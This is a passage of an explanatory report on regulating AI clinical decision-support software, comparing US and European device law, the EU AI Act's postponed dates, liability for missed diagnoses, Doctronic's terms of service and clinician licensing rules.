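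In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that isn't legally a device. It warns that badly designed rules could delay access for patients, discourage investment and cede leadership to other countries. By contrast, the policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies sell them for health purposes.

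#### Doubts about legal authority

Lenz thinks the FDA could fit most of the proposed testing into its existing procedures but may need new powers for the monitoring. Arnold & Porter also says Congress might have to act. If the FDA approved a product in return for monitoring it could not enforce, patients would bear the added uncertainty without the protection that monitoring was meant to provide.

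Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Software that takes a history and prescribes a drug resembles both a doctor and a product, and this overlap is also at issue in the dispute over Doctronic. A test modelled on medical training makes the overlap more obvious, because the FDA would seem to be judging something like a practitioner. A state and the FDA could then reach different conclusions about the same software, or each could leave the difficult questions to the other.

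### European device law and Rule 11

The European Union regulates much more decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment of individual patients. The regulation does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the previous law, that a program checking prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses was a medical device. The card that warned the doctor about amoxicillin would therefore come from a regulated product in the EU.

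Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class:

| Software | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Same, if the decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Same, if the decisions could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
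| All other medical device software | I |

The maker of a class I product can usually declare for itself that the product meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in class III, because almost any missed diagnosis can be fatal. European guidance puts less software in that class by also considering how much the software influences the decision. Software that only informs a doctor can fall into class IIa even when the patient is critically ill, while software that makes the diagnosis in the same situation is class III.

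The argument for this system is that an outsider examines the evidence before patients depend on the tool. In the US, the developer of an exempt tool makes that judgement alone. However, a small company may be unable to bear the cost and the wait. A significant change can also require a new assessment, which can delay fixing a faulty product. A sensible reform would speed up low-risk changes but keep the initial assessment.

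Under the regulation, as under US law, whether a tool counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot may fall outside device law if its maker neither designs nor advertises it for diagnosis, even when many people use it for that.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI. Medical software is high-risk if it contains AI and device law requires a notified body to assess it. This covers most AI decision support in class IIa or above. A tool built entirely from simple if-then rules may not count as AI under the Act, though it can still be a medical device.

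The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and logs, and explain the system's limits to its users. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. A hospital using the system has to assign trained staff to oversee it and monitor how it works. These duties are more specific than device law on the points where clinicians' review tends to fail, but assigning someone to oversee the system doesn't ensure that they read the file.

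Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Separately listed uses, including triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The second row matters for services that sort patients by urgency, because the Act separately lists emergency triage as high-risk. It is less clear whether this covers an online interview that sends only some of its users to an emergency department.

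Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't comply while the technical standards are unfinished. But the delay also gives products already in use a long exemption, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date generally has to comply only after a significant change to its design. A supplier could therefore have a reason to release a product early and then avoid improving it, which is a bad incentive in a field where models change every few months.

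Some duties already apply. Since August 2025, suppliers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the companies that build on them. The FDA is only considering a voluntary file for this purpose. Since August 2026, chatbot makers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

#### Pending reform of device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on. The reform would rewrite Rule 11 so that more low-risk software falls into class I. It would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law.

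The main benefit would be that companies, which now face two overlapping sets of rules, would need only one set of documents and one assessment. The risk is that the old duties end before the new ones begin. Device law already requires evidence of safety and performance, but it is less detailed on training data and human oversight. Lawmakers could avoid this risk by keeping the AI Act's duties until the replacements are ready.

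### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device law. Under the British rules, software that lists diagnoses often falls into class I, so its maker can place it on the market without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

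In England, the health service also requires both the supplier and the organisation that uses the software to assess its clinical risks, keep a record of hazards and appoint a clinician responsible for safety. This gives hospitals a second check whatever the device class, but the supplier and the hospital carry it out themselves, and neither is independent of the decision to use the product.

### The four versions in Europe

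Under current EU law, all four versions of the developer's tool are medical devices:

| Version | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List for a doctor | IIa | It informs a diagnosis that the doctor makes |
| Same list for the patient | IIa or IIb | It informs the same decisions, but no doctor checks it first |
| List using a continuous oximeter signal | IIb | It monitors a vital sign whose changes can mean immediate danger |
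| Event within 24 hours | IIb or III | It influences urgent decisions about a patient who may be critically ill |

The exact class depends on the purpose and patients the maker specifies. A list that covers only colds and hay fever carries less risk than one meant for breathless patients. But all four versions must be assessed by a notified body, so any that uses AI will also be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028.

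The United States and Europe differ most on software that gives a doctor a list. An American developer can sell it without regulatory review if the doctor can check the basis for the list, while a European developer needs a certificate first. The American rule makes sense if doctors do check, but the studies at the Boston clinic and Cedars-Sinai give reason to doubt that they always do. The fourth criterion requires only that the software be intended to make checking possible. A hospital that buys an exempt tool therefore has to find out for itself whether its doctors read the reasons and whether the tool works for its patients.

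## Who is liable when remote advice causes harm

Suppose a 58-year-old man with nausea, an aching jaw and unusual tiredness answers online questions from his hospital's virtual clinic one evening. Eight months earlier, an exercise test at the same hospital showed poor blood flow to part of his heart. The result was stored as a scan, and the feed from the hospital record to the clinic's decision support tool leaves out scanned documents. The tool finds no sign of heart disease in his file, ranks indigestion first and suggests an antacid and a routine appointment. A remote doctor reads the summary, agrees and signs. The man is having a heart attack. By the time he reaches an emergency department the next morning, part of his heart muscle has died, and he can no longer do his job.

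A patient harmed by remote advice could sue the doctor, the hospital, the company that developed the decision support tool and the company that supplied the record software. In the United States the rules differ from state to state, but the main kinds of claim are similar.

### Negligence, product liability and contract terms

A patient claiming negligence must prove that the other party owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. For a doctor, reasonable care is what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation, which usually takes an expert witness to establish.

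Product liability concerns the product more than its makers' conduct. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. For a design defect, many US courts expect him to show that a safer design was feasible.

American courts have long been unsure whether software counts as a product, because they tend to treat information differently from goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two readers of a mushroom guide who had sued its publisher after eating poisonous mushrooms and needing liver transplants. A diagnostic tool also supplies information, but unlike a book, it processes the patient's own data.

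Contract terms determine who pays among the parties that agreed to them. A supplier's contract with a hospital may limit what the supplier owes, or make the hospital cover claims against the supplier. A patient may also click through terms of service that deny or limit liability. Courts refuse to enforce some of these terms. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California struck down a hospital form that required patients to give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission.

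### The four claims

| Defendant | Main claim | What the man must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote doctor | Negligence | A competent doctor would have suspected the heart | The symptoms were vague and the file showed no heart disease |
| Hospital | Negligence, its own or its doctor's | The doctor was negligent, or the hospital failed to test the feed or allow time for review | The doctor is a contractor; the hospital relied on its suppliers |
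| Tool developer | Product liability or negligence | A defect in the tool contributed to the missed diagnosis | The data were incomplete and a doctor made the decision |
| Record vendor | Product liability or negligence | Its software, and not the hospital's settings, dropped the test | The hospital configured the feed and accepted it |

The claim against the doctor is the most straightforward. He almost certainly took on a duty of care when he approved treatment for a particular patient, even though they never spoke. Jaw pain and nausea are known signs of a heart attack, so an expert could testify that a competent doctor would have called the man or sent him to hospital. The fact that nobody showed the doctor the test result helps him only a little, because he could have asked the man about past heart tests.

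A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the doctor works for an outside company, the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it never tested the data feed with test patients or expected doctors to clear a file every 90 seconds. That claim doesn't depend on the doctor's conduct, but the patient would need internal records to prove it, and he can usually demand those only after he has sued.

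The patient could argue that the developer should have made the tool ask about heart disease directly, or show the doctor that it had received no heart tests. Either change is cheap, so he could easily show that a safer design was possible. The developer would argue that the doctor was responsible. In many states, a maker of drugs or devices fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to warn the patient. This defence is weaker when a tool communicates directly with patients.

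The developer might also reply that its tool misses fewer heart attacks than the average doctor. The FDA's August discussion paper raises such a comparison as a test for approval, but Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this test would fit with legal liability for harm. A good average is relevant to whether the tool's design was reasonable, but a doctor with an excellent record is still liable for a single careless mistake.

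In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks most state-law injury claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Software exempt from device law has no such protection, so a developer that avoids review gives up a possible defence.

The record vendor is the hardest party to hold liable. The man has no contract with it, and the fault may lie in a setting that the hospital chose. He would need an expert to trace the missing document through both systems. If the vendor's contract makes the hospital cover such claims, the hospital may end up paying even if he wins against the vendor.

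### Proving that the mistake caused the damage

In most states the man has to show that he would more likely than not have escaped the damage if the defendant had acted properly. Suppose that 80 of 100 such patients avoid lasting damage with prompt treatment, and 45 of 100 with treatment the next morning. Late treatment then leaves 55 patients damaged, prompt treatment only 20. If prompt treatment never harms a patient who would have done well with late treatment, the delay accounts for this share of the damage:

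share due to delay = (80 − 45) ÷ (100 − 45) = 64%

That is more than half, so his claim can succeed. If prompt treatment had saved only 60 of 100, the share would be 15 ÷ 55, or 27%, and the claim would fail in a state that applies this rule strictly. Some states instead let a patient recover part of the damages for the lost chance of a better result.

To win against the record vendor, the man must also show that the doctor would have acted differently after seeing the exercise test. If that is 70% likely, the chance that the omission caused the damage is 0.70 × 0.64, or about 45%. Juries rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a defence lawyer can dispute each step of the causal argument. The claim against the doctor doesn't need this extra proof if the symptoms alone called for a heart check. This is one reason a patient's lawyer may concentrate on the doctor even when the first error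 happened in the software.

If several defendants lose, the jury may divide the fault. Suppose it sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 50% to the doctor, 20% each to the hospital and the developer, and 10% to the vendor. In some states, each pays only its own share. In others, the patient can collect the whole amount from one of them, which then has to recover the rest from the others. If the tool came from a small company with little money or insurance, a patient in the first group of states may be unable to collect that company's share.

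### The doctor's double exposure

The doctor in this case followed wrong advice, but he would also have risked liability if the tool had warned of a heart attack and he had overridden it. In both situations, the legal test is whether a competent doctor would have done the same. Software advice doesn't set that standard, though a lawyer can use it as evidence. The lawyer can ask why a doctor who followed bad advice didn't think for himself, or use the log to show that a doctor who rejected good advice had the answer on his screen.

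Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors run a greater legal risk by overriding correct advice than by following wrong advice. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it. The participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

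| Version of the story | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Rejecting an AI warning clearly raised the radiologist's risk of losing the lawsuit. The radiologist had little or no protection when the AI made the same mistake. The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be chance. In further versions, participants learned how often the AI was wrong. When they knew that half of its alarms were false, they blamed the radiologist less for rejecting one, at least in the brain bleed case. Keeping a tool's error rates on file may therefore help a service's doctors as well as its patients.

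In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults in 2021 to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care didn't bring a similar benefit.

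Both experiments therefore give a doctor who fears a lawsuit some reason to follow the software, at least when its advice is conventional. This incentive is a concern because automation bias already easily leads doctors to accept wrong suggestions. Doctors who form their own view first may fare better in court. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A telemedicine doctor could get some of the same protection by noting a diagnosis before opening the tool's list.

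The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the participants were reacting to a page of text. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never get to a jury. Reading a scan is also different from reviewing an interview summary.

Doctors may also have duties under civil-rights law. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), a federal rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who relies on a tool known to work badly for some group of patients could face questions under that rule as well as in a malpractice case.

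### Court cases and settlements so far

Courts have decided few cases about AI advice. In 2024 Stanford professor Michelle Mello and Neel Guha published a review of about 800 US cases involving software. Only 51 concerned physical injury, and most of the software was conventional rather than AI. Patients sued over faulty record and drug-management software, doctors' reliance on a program's recommendation, and software inside devices such as surgical robots.

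The closest precedent for the missing exercise test is *Lowe v. Cerner*. A patient in Virginia suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family argued that the design of an order screen in Cerner's record software had turned the doctor's order for continuous oxygen monitoring into one for less frequent checks. A trial judge threw out the claim, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2022. The ruling means that a record vendor can't assume such a case will end before trial, but it doesn't establish that Cerner was at fault.

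The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from outside medicine. A 14-year-old user of a Character Technologies chatbot killed himself, and his mother sued. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The ruling helps patients who want to sue the developer of a medical chatbot, but it doesn't bind other courts.

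Governments have also obtained settlements over clinical software. The health-records company Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million after taking money from an opioid maker to design decision-support alerts that would increase prescriptions. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital charts, over allegedly misleading claims about the software's error rate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Neither settlement compensated an individual patient for a wrong diagnosis, so they are of little help in predicting what the man with the heart attack could expect.

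### Doctronic's terms of service

In Utah's prescription pilot, Doctronic tried to settle the question in advance by disclaiming liability for the system in its terms. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026, therefore questioned who would be accountable for errors. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several of Doctronic's terms.

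The most serious problems were in section 8.2, which stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", that the service created no doctor–patient relationship, and that the company wasn't liable for harm from delayed care or from a user misreading its output. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of the user's fees, whichever was greater. If a court enforced that cap for the man with the heart attack, a developer's $200,000 share of his damages could fall to $200.

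The office reasoned that Doctronic was helping to issue real prescriptions and so was exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims. It proposed three changes:

- Doctronic would remove the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place.
- It would delete the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI prescription renewals.
- The damages cap would no longer apply to claims over renewals made in the pilot.

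It wanted comparable changes to related disclaimers elsewhere in the terms.

The proposals would help pilot patients, who would otherwise have to persuade a court to ignore the terms they had accepted. They would also affect what patients could recover from insurance. Doctronic said at launch that it had malpractice cover for its AI, but an insurer normally pays only what the company it covers legally owes, so terms that limit the company's liability to $200 also make the policy nearly worthless to the patient.

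But the second and third changes cover only prescription renewals. Someone who asks the same company's chatbot about nausea and an aching jaw would still be subject to the $200 cap. A hospital that sends patients to an outside tool should read the terms its patients must accept, because a patient who can't recover damages from the developer has more reason to sue the hospital.

### Who should answer for the software

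In October 2026, provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices based on generative AI. Vaidya reports that they argued the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The doctor who approved the antacid could not inspect the model or its training data, and he may not have known which version he was using.

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, it received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules rather than add new ones. The hospitals' association raised the possibility of monitoring duties for manufacturers in its letter (AHA, 2025). RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the device industry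 groups' argument that existing controls after release were sufficient.

In the 2026 debate, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, has called for the FDA to consider whether a person checks a tool's output before it leads to treatment, and how qualified that person is. A tool that only prepares information for a later appointment would then count as less risky than one that tells a patient to change a dose immediately.

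That is a reasonable description of risk, but it puts more responsibility on doctors. If the developer has lighter duties because a doctor will check the output, safety depends more on that check, and a lawyer can ask why it failed. The argument holds only where the reviewer has the time and information to catch the error. In the man's case, the reviewer had neither the exercise test nor any sign that it was missing.

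Telemedicine companies employ clinicians and may also build software, so a company that does both could be held liable as the manufacturer and as the doctor's employer. The industry's lobby group, ATA Action, joined the call for manufacturer accountability, according to Pennic.

A device maker would remain responsible for proving that its product is safe and effective even if its model supplier gave the FDA a confidential file, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A developer that buys its model from a supplier should therefore negotiate who pays if a model update causes an injury.

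The FDA can require companies to test, monitor and report, but it could not settle the man's lawsuit, because state law largely decides who compensates an injured patient. Doctors are therefore also pressing for changes to liability rules. The AMA supports apportioning liability for AI and limiting physicians' liability for its errors and performance problems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises a brief the AMA published in early November, which gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on the push for legal protection and on how more capable systems are making it less clear what counts as negligence.

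Protecting doctors from liability makes sense for errors they had no realistic way to notice, such as a wrong dose caused by a hidden software fault. Broader protection would give them less reason to read the patient's file. It could also leave the patient with nobody to sue if the developer's terms exclude liability. Lawmakers who want to protect doctors should first make sure that patients can enforce claims against the developer.

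### The new European product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, largely settles whether software is a product. It expressly covers software, including AI and programs used over the internet, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although one that is substantially modified after that date can count as new.

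The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The directive makes that proof easier. If the man presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the man shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. This could help him because he would struggle to trace the dropped scan through two companies' software.

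A developer remains liable for defects that arise after release because of its own updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can't exclude liability to the injured person in its terms, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 cap would have no effect on such a claim. The doctor's signature doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient either. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together caused the damage, the developer can be liable to the patient for all of it and then try to recover part from the doctor or hospital under national law.

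The record vendor can also be liable if its software is defective. A hospital that substantially changes a tool outside the developer's control can legally become its manufacturer. Otherwise, the directive doesn't cover medical care, so claims against the doctor and the hospital still depend on each country's negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

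The boundary between software and information remains uncertain. The directive's introduction excludes mere information, such as the content of digital files, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A tool that produces advice for one patient is covered as software, but its developer may still argue that a particular sentence of that advice was only information.

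The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. National laws can differ on some points, including whether a company can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was insufficient for anyone to discover the defect. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must still interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state.

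The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU changes. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old directive, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object.

### Licences for clinicians and limits on software

In the United States, a remote clinician usually needs a licence in the state where the patient is during the consultation. If a patient lives in Ohio but falls ill on a trip to Florida, his Ohio doctor may not be allowed to treat him by video. More than 40 states have joined a compact that speeds up applications, but a doctor still receives a separate licence from each state. Some states, including Florida, let out-of-state clinicians register for telehealth instead. An online interview should therefore record the patient's current location, which an ambulance crew would also need.

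Practising without a licence can lead to discipline or prosecution, and an insurer may refuse to pay. In most states, the lack of a licence doesn't by itself prove negligence, so the patient still has to show that the care was poor.

In the EU, by contrast, the rules on cross-border healthcare treat telemedicine as taking place in the country where the provider is established. In 2025 the Court of Justice limited this to care delivered entirely at a distance. If a remote doctor in one country sends a colleague to examine a patient at home in another, the colleague therefore has to follow the rules of the patient's country.

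Software holds no medical licence, and states differ on what it may do without one:

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| California | AI products may not use titles or wording that imply care from a licensed clinician |
| Oregon | AI may not call itself a nurse |
| Illinois | AI may not provide therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care |
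| Texas | Clinicians may use AI for diagnosis but have to review the records it creates and tell the patient |
| Utah | Companies in state pilots may let AI renew some prescriptions and, for acne, start them |

A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the product. The same software could therefore be legal to use for prescribing in one state but not in another.

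Rules on titles are easier to enforce than rules on what counts as practising medicine, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot calls itself "Dr" more easily than it can decide when a list of possible causes becomes a diagnosis. But a developer can comply with a rule on titles by changing a few words, while patients go on using the advice as before.

A medical board can investigate the remote doctor, order more training or stop him from practising, even if the patient never sues, but it has no such power over the tool because the tool has no licence. In Utah the state can end a pilot, but elsewhere a patient who wants the software's part in an injury examined may have to persuade the hospital, complain to a device regulator or go to court.
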